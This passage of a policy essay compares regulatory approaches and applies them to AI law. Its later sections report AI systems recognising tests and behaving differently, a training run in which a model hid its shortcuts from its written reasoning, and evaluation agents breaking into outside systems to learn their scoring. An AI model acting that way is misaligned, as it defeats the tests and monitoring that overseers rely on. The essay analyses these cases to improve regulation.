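The old American standard required upper and lower beams and set minimum and maximum light levels for each at particular points. The light limits were performance requirements, but they assumed a headlamp with two fixed patterns. NHTSA's accounts differ on whether the standard banned adaptive beams. In the 2022 rule, NHTSA blames the delay largely on industry uncertainty about what the standard allowed, while NHTSA (2024), in a notice refusing to reconsider the rule, states that the old standard had not permitted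 them. For a carmaker deciding whether to install adaptive beams, an unclear standard was not very different from a ban.

Toyota asked NHTSA for a change in 2013. The agency proposed one in 2018 and finished it more than three years later, after Congress had ordered it to act. American law requires car safety standards to use objective terms, so NHTSA could not copy the European test, in which an engineer drives the car on public roads and judges the glare. It wrote a track test that measures glare with light meters on straight and curved sections.

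The track test has become another obstacle. In May 2026, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Forvia Hella ready to light the night with ADB*, only Tesla and Rivian sold cars with adaptive beams in the United States. Michael Larson, a General Motors engineer who chaired the industry's task force on the technology, said the glare limits were so strict that today's ordinary low beams would fail. Larson has an interest in an easier test, but the small number of cars on sale four years later supports him. The delay since 2022 comes from a performance standard, although the story is usually used as an example of an outdated prescriptive rule.

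NHTSA concluded that it could not practicably quantify the rule's benefits and costs, so there is no official estimate of the harm caused by the delay. It cites a finding that 29% of American road deaths in 2014 happened in the dark on unlit roads. Better headlights could have prevented only some of these, since alcohol and fatigue played a part in many. NHTSA also had a reason to be cautious, because when it asked the public about headlights in 2001, it received more than 5,000 comments, mostly about glare.

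### Password rules

For years, websites required passwords to include a capital letter, a number and a symbol. Much of this goes back to a 2004 guideline from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. The guideline treated passwords chosen under such rules as harder to guess, but Bill Burr, who wrote it, had little data on the passwords people choose. In 2017 he told the Wall Street Journal that he regretted much of the advice.

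People respond predictably to rules about which kinds of characters a password must contain. Someone who wanted to use "password" switches to "Password1!", and attackers know to try that. *Of Passwords and People* (Komanduri et al., 2011) compared password policies in a large online study. It found that requiring only a length of 16 characters produced passwords that were harder to guess than those created under an eight-character rule with every kind of symbol, and users found the longer passwords less annoying.

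NIST reversed its advice on password composition rules in 2017, 13 years after issuing it. The 2017 version told organisations they "should not" impose such rules, according to Enzoic's *NIST SP 800-63B Rev4*, a blog post by a password-security company. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) changed this to "shall not", 21 years after the original advice, and instead requires at least 15 characters for a password used on its own. That revision alone took NIST almost four years, with two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments.

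NIST wrote its password guideline for federal agencies, and other organisations copied it voluntarily. They can keep using the old version because NIST has no power to make a bank or a shop change its login page. The harm is mostly wasted time and weaker passwords spread over a huge number of people, and nobody has a good estimate of the total.

### An AI law organised by use

The European Commission's draft AI Act, proposed in April 2021, sorted systems by their "intended purpose". A system for screening job applicants or scoring borrowers was high-risk and had to meet a long list of requirements, while most others had few duties or none. This suited software built for one job, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no single purpose to declare. Under the draft, most duties would have fallen on the company that adapted the model for a high-risk use, which might know little about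 the model's training or data.

The draft of the EU's AI Act was out of date on general-purpose systems when the Commission published it, because OpenAI had released GPT-3, a model that could already do many different tasks, in 2020. The governments negotiating the law circulated text on these systems a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, although ChatGPT is commonly said to have taken lawmakers by surprise. The European Parliament added duties for the developers of such models in June 2023, and the final law has a separate chapter on them.

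No company ever had to comply with the 2021 text, so the main harms were extra negotiation and uncertainty. The problem was in how the draft defined who had to meet its requirements, so changing the form of those requirements would not have helped. The case is also not quite a failure of prescriptive rules, because the draft required a risk management system for high-risk systems, which is a management-based rule.

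### What such stories can prove

Of the four older cases, only the password rules were a safety precaution written before there was good evidence, so "regulators acted too early" describes most of them poorly. The Locomotive Act stayed in force after the vehicles it was written for were gone, the export limits weakened products by design, and the headlight standard was reasonable until a better technology arrived.

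A bigger problem is that writers choose these examples because the rules failed. They rarely write about a rule that works for decades, such as the requirement that a fire door open outwards. Four well-known failures therefore can't show how often prescriptive rules become obsolete. To measure that, someone would have to take every prescriptive rule that an agency issued in, say, 1990, and count how many were obsolete ten years later.

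The stories also leave out rules that came too late. Between 1839 and 1852, after the ineffective boiler law and before the effective one, explosions on the western rivers killed 1,557 people, according to Langlois and colleagues. After the 1852 law, there were about 63% fewer explosions than the earlier trend predicted. If a similar law had been in force from 1839 and had reduced deaths by the same proportion, nearly 1,000 of those people would have survived. That estimate is generous, since some of the safer equipment did not exist in 1839. Even so, the harm from the delay is far better documented than the harm from the red flag law. Similarly, New York did not require people to wear seat belts until 1984, 14 years after the Australian state of Victoria did.

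These failures show that removing a rule can be very slow. Parliament took about eight years to accommodate the car, and NHTSA took nearly nine to act on Toyota's petition. If a rule about language models took eight years to remove, one still in force in December 2026 could date from before GPT-2. These cases are famous partly because they took so long, and the rule on car ignitions shows that Congress can act within a year when a requirement annoys millions of voters every day. An obscure technical requirement for five AI companies would not create that kind of pressure.

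### A checklist for drafters

Some prescriptions are reasonably safe to write early:

- Duties to report, keep records and admit inspectors. California's 1917 boiler orders required inspection reports on set forms within 21 days, and Cook notes that today's orders still contain this language. An AI law could require incident reports without assuming anything about how models work.
- Precautions against a cause that someone has demonstrated. Stealing a model means copying a file, so a drafter can require basic controls on who may reach the weights.
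- Orders to stop when a test fails or no adequate safeguard exists, as long as someone keeps the test up to date.
- Requirements that let a company substitute something at least as good, provided that an official has to answer the request by a deadline. Toyota's experience shows what can happen without one.

Naming a particular technique, such as having a monitor read a model's written reasoning, is riskier, as is putting a technical number, such as a compute threshold, into a statute. A drafter should also decide what happens to products already in use. California let old boilers keep running but required a wider margin between working pressure and bursting pressure as they aged. When the export limits on encryption ended, nobody required websites to switch off the weak ciphers.

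Several signs suggest that a prescription is failing:

- Companies comply, but the harm does not fall. Inspectors certified plenty of steamboats under the 1838 law.
- People meet the requirement in the same predictable way, as they did with "Password1!".
- Companies make a special version of a product for one country, and it is worse than the one they sell elsewhere.
- Firms keep asking for permission to use something that already works abroad. Volkswagen and BMW both sought exemptions for adaptive headlights while Toyota's petition was pending.
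- Safety stops improving although inspections continue. *Running Out of Steam* (2007), a history of federal locomotive inspection, found that it sharply reduced defects in the 1920s, at a high cost, but that safety gains stalled after 1932.

Complaints that a rule is too hard or too expensive are weaker evidence that it came too early. Californian boiler makers feared that adopting the national Code would lose them their market to eastern firms. According to Cook, the state's largest manufacturer then built more boilers in three years than in the previous ten, and they were 30% cheaper. Carmakers called a 2003 side-impact test too difficult, but their engineers then redesigned the doors and the cars passed.

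## Performance standards and harms too rare to measure

A performance standard lets a company replace an outdated precaution without asking permission, but the regulator needs a test that distinguishes safe products from dangerous ones. Such a test exists for medicine bottles. Designing one for a catastrophe that has never happened is much harder, and running a poor test more often doesn't necessarily help.

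### Five decisions and a medicine bottle

The drafter of a performance standard has to:

1. choose the outcome to regulate, or a proxy that comes earlier in the chain of events and reliably tracks it;
2. design the test, including who or what takes part and under which conditions;
3. set the pass mark, and decide what happens when a result is close to it;
4. decide who runs the test, and whether the company must prove that it passes or the regulator must prove that it fails;
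5. decide how often to repeat the test, and whether to repeat it on products already in use.

*The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) warns that standards that differ on points like these can have very different effects. The success of performance standards in one industry is therefore weak evidence that they will work in another.

The American rule on child-resistant packaging, which covers medicines and many household chemicals, is a good model. Its text, in eCFR's *Poison Prevention Packaging*, forbids the Consumer Product Safety Commission to prescribe specific packaging designs. Testers can't expose children to poison, so they measure whether a child can open the package as a proxy for poisoning.

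The tester seats two children, aged between three and a half and four and a quarter, in a familiar place such as their nursery school. The tester gives each child a package and asks them to open it. They have five minutes and may bang it or pry at it. If either fails, the tester shows them how to open it, and they try for another five minutes. No more than 20% of a group of children may come from one site, and no tester may handle more than 30% of them, so that one unusual nursery or discouraging tester can't determine the result.

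At least 85% of the children must fail to open the package before the demonstration, and at least 80% over the full ten minutes. For most packages, 90% of a panel of older adults must also be able to use it properly.

Close results lead to more testing. The first group has 50 children, and the package passes if no more than three open it in the first five minutes and no more than five in the full ten. It fails if 11 or more open it early or 15 or more open it in total. If the result is in between, the test adds another 50 children at a time, up to 200, when the limits are 30 early and 40 in total. A package can pass with 15% of children opening it early in a group of 200, but only 6% in a group of 50. The manufacturer needs a wider margin with a small group because it can produce a good result by luck.

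The pass mark for child-resistant packaging is well below 100%. The legal definition allows for some children opening it, because a bottle that takes a child ten minutes to open gives an adult time to notice.

### What the caps achieved

Rodgers (1996), in *The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs*, studied death rates from accidentally swallowing oral prescription drugs among American children under five, using data from 1964 to 1992. The packaging requirement began to cover prescription drugs in 1974. Rodgers used a time-series regression to estimate how far the later rates fell below what they would have been without the requirement, allowing for long-term safety trends and changes in how many prescription drugs people took.

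The estimate was 1.40 fewer deaths a year per million children (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.95), about 45% below the projected rate. Over 19 years, that is roughly 460 deaths avoided, with a range of about 280 to 640 if the interval is scaled the same way.

The study had no comparison group, so some other change that began at about the same time could explain the result. Rodgers also worked for the commission that runs the packaging rule, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver* (1996). But even the low end of the range is a large effect for a change in packaging. *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, a medical review, reports that more than half of child poisonings still involve compliant packaging. That figure doesn't by itself show that the packaging fails, since nearly every poisoning would involve such packaging if nearly every medicine came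 in it.

The standard had a flaw, because many adults also found the caps hard to open. Some left the bottle open afterwards, which made poisoning more likely. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (Coglianese, The Regulatory Review, 2017) calls this "tunnel vision", where companies reach the required goal by sacrificing something else people care about. The test did include adults, but only those aged 18 to 45 until a revision published in the Federal Register (1995), and stiff fingers are more common later in life. The early American airbag test had a similar gap. It used dummies the size of an average man, and some airbags that passed endangered children and smaller adults.

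### Diesel engines and a predictable test

In the 1990s, American truck engines had to meet an emissions limit in a laboratory test. According to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, the test averaged results across more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. Manufacturers programmed their engines to run cleanly under those conditions. After some time on the open road, the engines switched to a setting that saved fuel but released more nitrogen oxides, which help form smog.

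The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sued in 1998, and the manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million, the largest settlement the agency had ever collected. Coglianese and Nash report in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the excess pollution totaled more than a million tons and may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths.

Volkswagen did much the same with its diesel cars for nearly seven years, until the scandal broke in 2015. The cars met the limit when connected to laboratory monitors, but on the road they released more than 40 times the permitted amount. The company lost its chief executive and faced a $14.7 billion judgment.

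In both cases, the test was unreliable because it was so predictable that an engine's computer could recognise it. The limit and the measuring equipment had no obvious fault. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have helped, because the engines would have passed them all.

Coglianese and Nash (2017), in *The Law of the Test*, argue that the flexibility of performance standards invites companies to choose methods that satisfy the test but defeat its purpose. They also think the EPA could have foreseen the Volkswagen scandal. The agency already had a better test for trucks. Its rule for heavy-duty diesel engines (EPA, 2005) required manufacturers to measure emissions from vehicles in regular service, using portable equipment. Volkswagen's deception began a few years later in passenger cars, which the rule did not cover.

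The truck rules also ban "defeat devices" (eCFR, *Prohibition of defeat devices*), and the EPA may test an engine under conditions it would meet in normal use. The ban is a prescriptive rule that protects a performance standard. An AI law could similarly forbid developers to train a model to behave differently in evaluations, but that would not cover a model that learned to do so without anyone intending it.

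### Leaky buildings

New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building standards with a performance-based code in the early 1990s. Within a few years, many new homes leaked, especially those with panels or synthetic stucco on the outside walls. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) reports early suggestions that up to 18,000 homes were affected. *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies* (Mosley, 2025) cites much higher estimates, from 42,000 buildings at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion to 89,000 at NZ$23 billion. In one Auckland complex of 61 townhouses, decay made parts of some homes unsafe, and the price of a unit fell from $850,000 to about $420,000.

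The main failure was in oversight. A developer could have a building certified by the local council or by a private certifier, whose certificate the council had to accept. The law did not require inspections during construction. Many certifiers had little training, and neither they nor the councils could judge whether an unfamiliar wall system would keep water out. Developers could also build in districts with lenient councils. May calls the result a race to the bottom. AI developers might likewise pick lenient evaluators if they could choose their own, especially if they were also paying them.

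Better certifiers would still have had trouble with the code. An official inquiry found that the code gave too little detail on keeping out moisture and had no approved methods for doing so. Certifiers also have to judge a wall when the building is finished, but a wall can take years to leak, so they have to predict whether it will.

Performance-based regulation wasn't solely to blame. Mosley also points to a 1995 change in the timber standard that allowed builders to use untreated pine, which rots more easily once wet. Both official inquiries still supported the performance-based approach. According to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a study of the New Zealand system, the country replaced the regime in 2004 with one that was more conservative but still performance-based.

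### Salmonella in ground beef

The American meat rules of 1996 required plants to plan, and also had inspectors test samples of ground beef. A plant failed if more than 7.5% of its samples contained *Salmonella*, a limit the Department of Agriculture had calculated from the national prevalence. A plant that failed three rounds of testing in a row would lose its inspectors, without whom it could not legally sell meat.

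Supreme Beef, a meat-grinding company, failed the first round of tests with 47% of samples contaminated and the second with 20.8%. The company said its own tests on parallel samples from the second round had found 7.5% contaminated, exactly the pass mark. After a third round, the department moved to withdraw its inspectors, and the company sued.

The company won its case in the Fifth Circuit, *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2001). The department had relied on a power to act against insanitary conditions inside a plant, but Supreme Beef blamed the beef trimmings it bought, which it said carried more *Salmonella* than other cuts. Inspectors tested only the finished product, not the incoming meat, so a failed test could not show whether the contamination came from the plant or its suppliers. The department also never claimed that *Salmonella* indicated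 the more dangerous bacteria that make meat illegal to sell.

So the proxy failed mainly as a basis for using the department's legal powers. The test was still a reasonable measure of the contamination in what people were buying, whoever had caused it. USDA could still act against plants for poor sanitation or for violating the planning rule, but it could no longer suspend inspection solely because a plant failed the test. A drafter can avoid this problem by giving the regulator explicit power over whatever the test measures, or by requiring measurements before and after the company's work to isolate what the company added.

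### The arithmetic of rare harm

Bottle caps, engines, walls and ground beef fail often enough for a regulator to count the failures. Coglianese and colleagues distinguish standards for these from standards for rare catastrophes, where they say performance has to be predicted because it can't be measured directly.

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

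(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | about 470 |
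| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | about 4.7 million |

A million trials without a failure would not show that a system's failure rate is below one in a million, because a system with a rate of exactly one in a million would pass them all 37% of the time.

The drafter also has to decide whether to apply the limit to a company's observed failure rate or to the upper bound on its true rate. If the limit is one in 1,000, a developer that runs 100 trials and sees no failures has an observed rate of zero, but its true rate could be as high as 3%. A standard based only on the observed rate rewards companies for testing less. The packaging rule deals with this by allowing fewer openings when the test group is small.

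Whether a failure rate of one in a million is safe enough depends on how often people use the system and how much harm each failure could do. At that rate, a service that answers 100 million requests a day would fail about 100 times daily. That might be tolerable if a failure meant a rude reply, but not if it meant usable instructions for a weapon.

Some harms are naturally measured per year of operation. To show that a model causes a catastrophe less than once in 1,000 years of use, a regulator would need 3,000 model-years without one. With 20 models in service, that would take 150 years, but the models would change in less than a year.

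### Why representative trials are harder to get

Software makes large numbers of trials possible. At hypothetical prices of one cent per test prompt and $10 per agent task, three million prompts would cost $30,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer, and three million agent tasks would cost $30 million, which is large but feasible. Each trial must also be an independent draw from the situations the system will meet in real use, which is harder to achieve.

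Near-copies of a prompt add little information. Rewording each of 1,000 questions 3,000 times makes three million prompts, but if the model responds the same way to every wording of a question, they are equivalent to only about 1,000 trials. The upper bound is then three in 1,000, not one in a million.

Gaps in test coverage are a worse problem. Suppose the tests cover 99% of real use and the model never fails there, but it fails once in 1,000 attempts in the 1% nobody thought to test. Its overall failure rate is one in 100,000, ten times the target. More trials in the 99% would never reveal this, just as more crash tests with a man-sized dummy would not have revealed the danger to children.

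For deliberate misuse, there may be no fixed failure rate to estimate. People who want a weapon keep trying prompts until one works, then reuse it and perhaps publish it. A prompt that only one person in ten million would hit on by chance could be in wide use a few days after someone finds it. Tests of child-resistant bottles do not have this problem, because one child's success does not help children elsewhere open the bottle.

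Engineers often try to avoid running millions of trials by dividing a rare accident into more common steps. Suppose an attacker must get past three safeguards that each fail once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a million attempts. Testing each safeguard 300 times takes 900 trials instead of three million. But if one in ten of the prompts that defeat the first safeguard also defeat the other two, the real rate is one in 1,000. Independence is especially doubtful when the safeguards are themselves AI models trained in similar ways.

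Participants in Coglianese and colleagues' workshop disagreed about how useful such calculations are. Some thought they were most useful when data was scarce, since an agency has to deal with the uncertainty anyway. Others were wary because no model covers every scenario. One participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", where companies interpret their own data and models so that their plans look safer than an outsider would judge them.

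### Capability evaluations as proxies

Evaluators have to rely on proxies to measure how much a model could help someone make biological weapons. A developer can cheaply run thousands of written virology questions overnight, but a person who can get the right answers from a model may still be unable to grow a cell culture.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) used a much more realistic proxy. In a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks. Unlike the *Salmonella* test, the trial had a baseline group who worked without the models' help, so it can estimate what the AI adds.

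This is fairly reassuring about the models in the trial, but a finding of "no significant difference" would make a poor pass mark. Suppose 5% of unaided novices could finish the tasks and the trial had two equal groups. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI help raised that figure to about 20%, and it would probably miss a doubling to 10%. A company would also be more likely to pass if it recruited fewer people, since smaller trials find fewer significant differences. A drafter could fix that by requiring the upper bound on the improvement to be below a set figure, but the trial might then need thousands of participants.

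The trial also took so long that the models were more than half a year old when the results came out in February 2026. Developers have since released much stronger ones. A written test can keep up with new releases, but it is a less direct measure of the harm.

### Models that recognise tests

Models that can tell a test from real use have much the same effect as Volkswagen's software, but nobody has to program the change in behaviour. Investigators could look for the switch in Volkswagen's code, whereas a model's weights are billions of numbers with no explicit instruction to behave differently in a test. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, trials without failures provide almost no information about how it behaves at other times.

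The EPA responded by measuring engines in regular service. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to sample real use, or to build tests from real tasks that are hard to distinguish from ordinary work. Monitoring real use would work well for frequent, minor failures, but it might not reveal a catastrophic failure until the catastrophe had happened.

Reading a model's written reasoning can fail to reveal what it is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

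Someone who judged that model by its written reasoning would have seen a large improvement, much of which came from the model no longer mentioning what it did. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. This was one accidental run, not a controlled experiment, so the effect may differ in size in other models. Still, it is a serious warning for drafters, because a legal pass mark for written reasoning would give every developer a reason to apply the same pressure on purpose. A company that failed would adjust the model's training until it passed, and the reasoning would become less useful as a warning sign. The law could instead require developers to monitor written reasoning and report what they find, without setting a required score.

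### How hard the tester tries

An AI model's test result depends heavily on the tester, whereas a fryer burns in much the same way whoever lights it. Coglianese and Crum note that small changes in a prompt produce different responses, and that cleverly worded prompts can sometimes get around a developer's restrictions. They also report that companies came to value skill at writing prompts enough to offer salaries of up to $335,000 for it.

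A test's result also depends on how many attempts it allows. If a model completes a dangerous task on 1% of attempts, a test that allows one attempt will usually find nothing. A tester who tries the same model 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent.

If a model completes a dangerous task under fair conditions, it can do it, but a failure shows only that this tester, with these tools and this much time, did not get it to succeed. A company that wants a low score can therefore get one by trying less hard, without faking any data.

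A drafter can reduce this problem by specifying what effort the test must involve. The packaging rule sets a time limit and has the tester show the children how to open the bottle. An AI rule could similarly require a minimum number of attempts and hours of expert work, access to the tools that real users have, and a version of the model without its usual refusals. Testers should also start with every published method of getting around the safeguards, just as the children are shown how to open the bottle. The result would still apply only to that level of effort, and a hostile government might put in 1,000 times more.

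Trying harder to measure rare harms carries its own risk. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems, which were not part of the test. California later sued over the incident. In August, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published a *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behaviour, which found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

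This creates two problems for performance standards. A score means little if the model is trying to manipulate it instead of doing the task. The test can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent, which rarely happens in tests of bottle caps or laboratory fire tests of fryers. A law that requires developers to test the limits of their models' hacking ability therefore also needs prescriptive rules for the test, such as isolation from outside networks and a person with the authority to stop it.

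### What can carry a pass mark

Coglianese and Crum argue against performance standards for AI largely because its uses are so varied. Rare harms would be difficult to measure even if a model had only one use, but this difficulty affects some requirements much more than others. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Requirement | Suitable for a pass mark? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can shut down every running copy of a model within 15 minutes | Yes | A surprise drill measures it directly |
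| The model refuses at least 999 of 1,000 harmful requests from a secret, regularly renewed set | Yes, as a minimum | Trials are cheap, but the result covers only requests of that kind |
| The model still answers at least 95% of legitimate biology questions | Yes | Failures are common enough to count |
| Expert testers find no general way around the safeguards in 500 hours | Yes, if the rule fixes the effort | The result shows resistance to that effort and no more |
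| The model scores above a set level on a test of dangerous skills | As a trigger for further duties | A high score is good evidence, but a low one may reflect weak testing |
| The model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon | No | Every test is a distant proxy, and nobody can prove the absence of an ability by failing to find it |
| The model will not act against its developer's wishes when it is not being tested | No | The tests cannot sample the situation that matters |
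| The chance of a catastrophe is below one in a million a year | No | There are no repeated trials to count |

The requirement about legitimate questions plays the same role as the adult test for bottle caps. Without it, a developer could pass the refusal test with a model that refuses every question about biology. Frustrated researchers might then switch to a less careful company's model, much as some adults left the aspirin bottle open.

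If the drafter of the refusal requirement wants 95% confidence that the model complies with no more than one in 1,000 of the requests it must refuse, the secret set needs about 3,000 of them and the model has to refuse every one. If it complies with one, the set has to grow to about 4,700. A regulator can manage that much testing and repeat it whenever the developer changes the model.

For the requirements in the last three rows, a pass mark could do real damage. A company that passed could tell the public, its own staff and later a court that its model met the federal standard for biological weapons risk, even though the test had not shown that the model was safe. Some of the same evaluations are still worth requiring. A regulator that receives the full results, including how many attempts the testers made and what help they had, can notice a sharp rise in scores from one model to the next,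 even if no score would show that either model was safe.

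## Management-based rules and their record

Management-based rules require a company to look for dangers and deal with them. Governments usually adopt them when no test can show that a product is safe. The lack of such a test also makes the rules hard to evaluate, because a regulator that can't measure a danger can't easily tell whether a rule has reduced it. The best evidence comes from rules on toxic chemicals and food, where researchers could count the harm.

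### The cycle

Most management-based rules require much the same cycle of steps. The food industry's version is called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP). This table shows what its steps might involve in a juice plant and how an AI law could adapt them.

| Step | Juice plant | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Identify hazards | Draw a flow chart of production and mark where bacteria could enter or survive | List the ways a model could cause serious harm, including before release |
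| Plan | Choose the points where the plant can control the hazard, and set a limit for each, such as a minimum temperature | Decide which test results will require which safeguards |
| Act | Heat the juice | Install the safeguards before anyone uses the model |
| Monitor | Log the temperature at set intervals | Keep attacking the safeguards and watch for misuse |
| Correct | Hold back underheated juice and repair the heater | Restrict the model and fix the fault |
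| Document | Keep the plan and logs for inspectors | Keep the plan and all test results, including the bad ones |

Under HACCP, as Coglianese and Lazer describe it, a plant that fails to meet a limit must remove the cause, bring the process back under control, prevent a repeat and keep the affected food off the market. An AI developer can't keep a faulty model out of use once it has published the weights, because it can't recall the copies. A drafter might therefore require developers to complete a stricter version of this correction process before they publish any weights.

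The rule must also specify when the cycle restarts. American chemical plants must update their safety procedures when a process changes, certify them every year and audit their compliance every three years. A developer that releases four models a year would release 12 between audits. For AI, a new model or a marked rise in capability is a better trigger than a fixed date.

### How much to dictate, approve and enforce

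Massachusetts specifies very little about what a plan for reducing toxic chemicals must contain. Its regulations require "a good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using less. The EPA's rule on chemical accidents is more specific, listing eight subjects that a plant's operating procedures must cover, including emergency shutdown and restarting afterwards. Coglianese and Lazer warn that some inspectors may interpret vague criteria in the company's favour, while very detailed criteria remove the flexibility that justified the rule. Agencies sometimes keep the binding text general and put the detail in optional guidance, although companies may feel obliged to follow that too.

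An AI law could specify the hazards and questions that every plan must cover without specifying the tests. For example, it could require each plan to cover models that only the company's own staff use. Small companies may still find such plans difficult to write. When American pipeline regulators extended planning requirements to local gas networks, many small utilities complained that they lacked the engineers to comply and would prefer prescriptive rules, according to the National Academies. The leading AI developers have plenty of engineers, but a fixed compute threshold could eventually cover companies that don't.

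A regulator can approve each plan in advance, keep it on file, or read it only during an inspection or after an accident. Canada approves fish processors' plans in advance, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has fewer resources for the job, does not. Coglianese and Lazer favour early involvement when it is unclear what a good plan looks like or when companies have a reason to treat planning as a formality, and both conditions apply to frontier AI.

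Five developers with four models each per year would produce only 20 plans, so the regulator would be limited mainly by its expertise. Expertise was a problem for American meat inspectors. In 2002, officials in the two largest inspection offices said they might need five more years to review all their plants' plans. An AI regulator with that kind of backlog would either delay every model or let companies work from plans that no outsider had read. Coglianese and Crum suggest a compromise in which developers whose systems have caused trouble before face stricter requirements, possibly including approval.

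The drafter must also decide whether to require companies to follow their plans. Massachusetts does not, yet about 80% of plants in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. That is encouraging, but the figure may include plants that carried out only a few of their projects, and many of the projects probably saved money, which AI safeguards often don't.

A developer that can be fined for breaking commitments in its safety framework has a reason to commit to less, or to rewrite the framework when a commitment becomes inconvenient. An enforceable plan therefore needs some minimum commitments that the developer can't remove on its own.

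### Toxic chemicals

The strongest evidence that planning requirements can work comes from American manufacturing. In the 1990s, 14 states adopted management-based rules for toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 plants and found that those subject to the rules reduced their toxic releases by more than the others, and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. In a companion study, reported in Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Bennear found that facilities subject to the rules reduced toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable facilities elsewhere.

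Massachusetts gave its law part of the credit for an 87% fall in toxic emissions between 1990 and 1999, but many other New England states without a comparable program also did better than the national average. Bennear's comparison group is therefore essential. It removes trends that affected every state, but it can't rule out that the 14 states differed in other ways, such as stricter enforcement of older laws.

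The data also come from the companies' own reports. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that better monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. Some of the improvement could therefore be a change in reporting.

Voluntary programs have a weaker record. About 300 metal-finishing firms in an EPA program that began in 1998 reported less pollution than in 1992, but many of their improvements had come before the program started. *Flexible Environmental Regulation* (Bennear and Coglianese, 2012) describes the gains from flexible regulation in general as marginal and sometimes only potential. Several participants in Coglianese and Nash's workshop thought the largest environmental improvements required big investments that no planning exercise would lead a company to make.

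### Juice, meat and oysters

The FDA extended HACCP to fruit and vegetable juice after a series of hazards linked to these products (*Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP)*, 2001). Large companies had to comply by January 2002 and the smallest by January 2004, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Juice HACCP Approaches a Milestone*.

Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 juice-related illnesses a year, and found that its benefits compared favourably with its estimated cost. They used national illness records from 1998 to 2008, which cover about seven years after the first deadline and five after the last. Their difference-in-differences method compares the change in a regulated group with the change in an unregulated one over the same period.

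This is good evidence that the juice rule worked, but less clear evidence that planning did. Juice makers also had to meet what Food Safety Magazine's *Recent FDA Juice HACCP Regulations* calls a "5-log performance standard", which means reducing dangerous bacteria by a factor of 100,000. The study can't separate the effect of writing a plan from the effect of having to kill the bacteria. The more useful lesson for a drafter may be the combination, in which the plant decided how to treat its juice but had to meet a measurable target.

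Compliance with the earlier food rules was poor. Three years after HACCP began for seafood, most fish processors still had inadequate plans. The FDA inspected each processor only once a year, and about half the time the product line it had chosen wasn't running, so inspectors could only read the paperwork. In meat and poultry, in-depth reviews of 47 plants found significant violations in 44, usually an incomplete hazard analysis. The 47 plants were fewer than 1% of all plants and may not have been typical.

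*Salmonella* nevertheless became 10% to 60% less common in meat and poultry, depending on the product, after the meat rule took effect. The rule may have helped even where plans were incomplete. But these figures come from a before-and-after comparison, and the separate *Salmonella* standard may have caused some of the decline.

The Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety* argues that HACCP failed for raw oysters because producers had no point in the process where they could remove the contamination, and reports that illnesses from oysters nearly doubled by 2011. The Mercatus Center is generally sceptical of regulation, and the doubling alone doesn't prove that the rule had no effect, but the explanation is convincing. A company can follow every step of the cycle and still achieve little if nobody knows how to control the hazard.

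### Piper Alpha and offshore safety cases

On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, and killed 167 people. Workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance, and the night shift started the pump without knowing this. The platform had a permit system to prevent this kind of mistake, but it had broken down in everyday use.

Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended in 1990 that operators produce safety cases. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Regulations made in 1992 required the operator of each offshore installation to show that it had identified the hazards that could cause a major accident and had reduced the risks as far as reasonably practicable. An installation can't operate until the regulator has accepted its case.

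No British offshore installation has since had a disaster on that scale, but this is weak evidence that safety cases work. If such a disaster would have happened once every 25 years on average without the reform, the chance of none in the 33 years from 1993 to 2026 would still have been about 27%. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take 75 years without a disaster.

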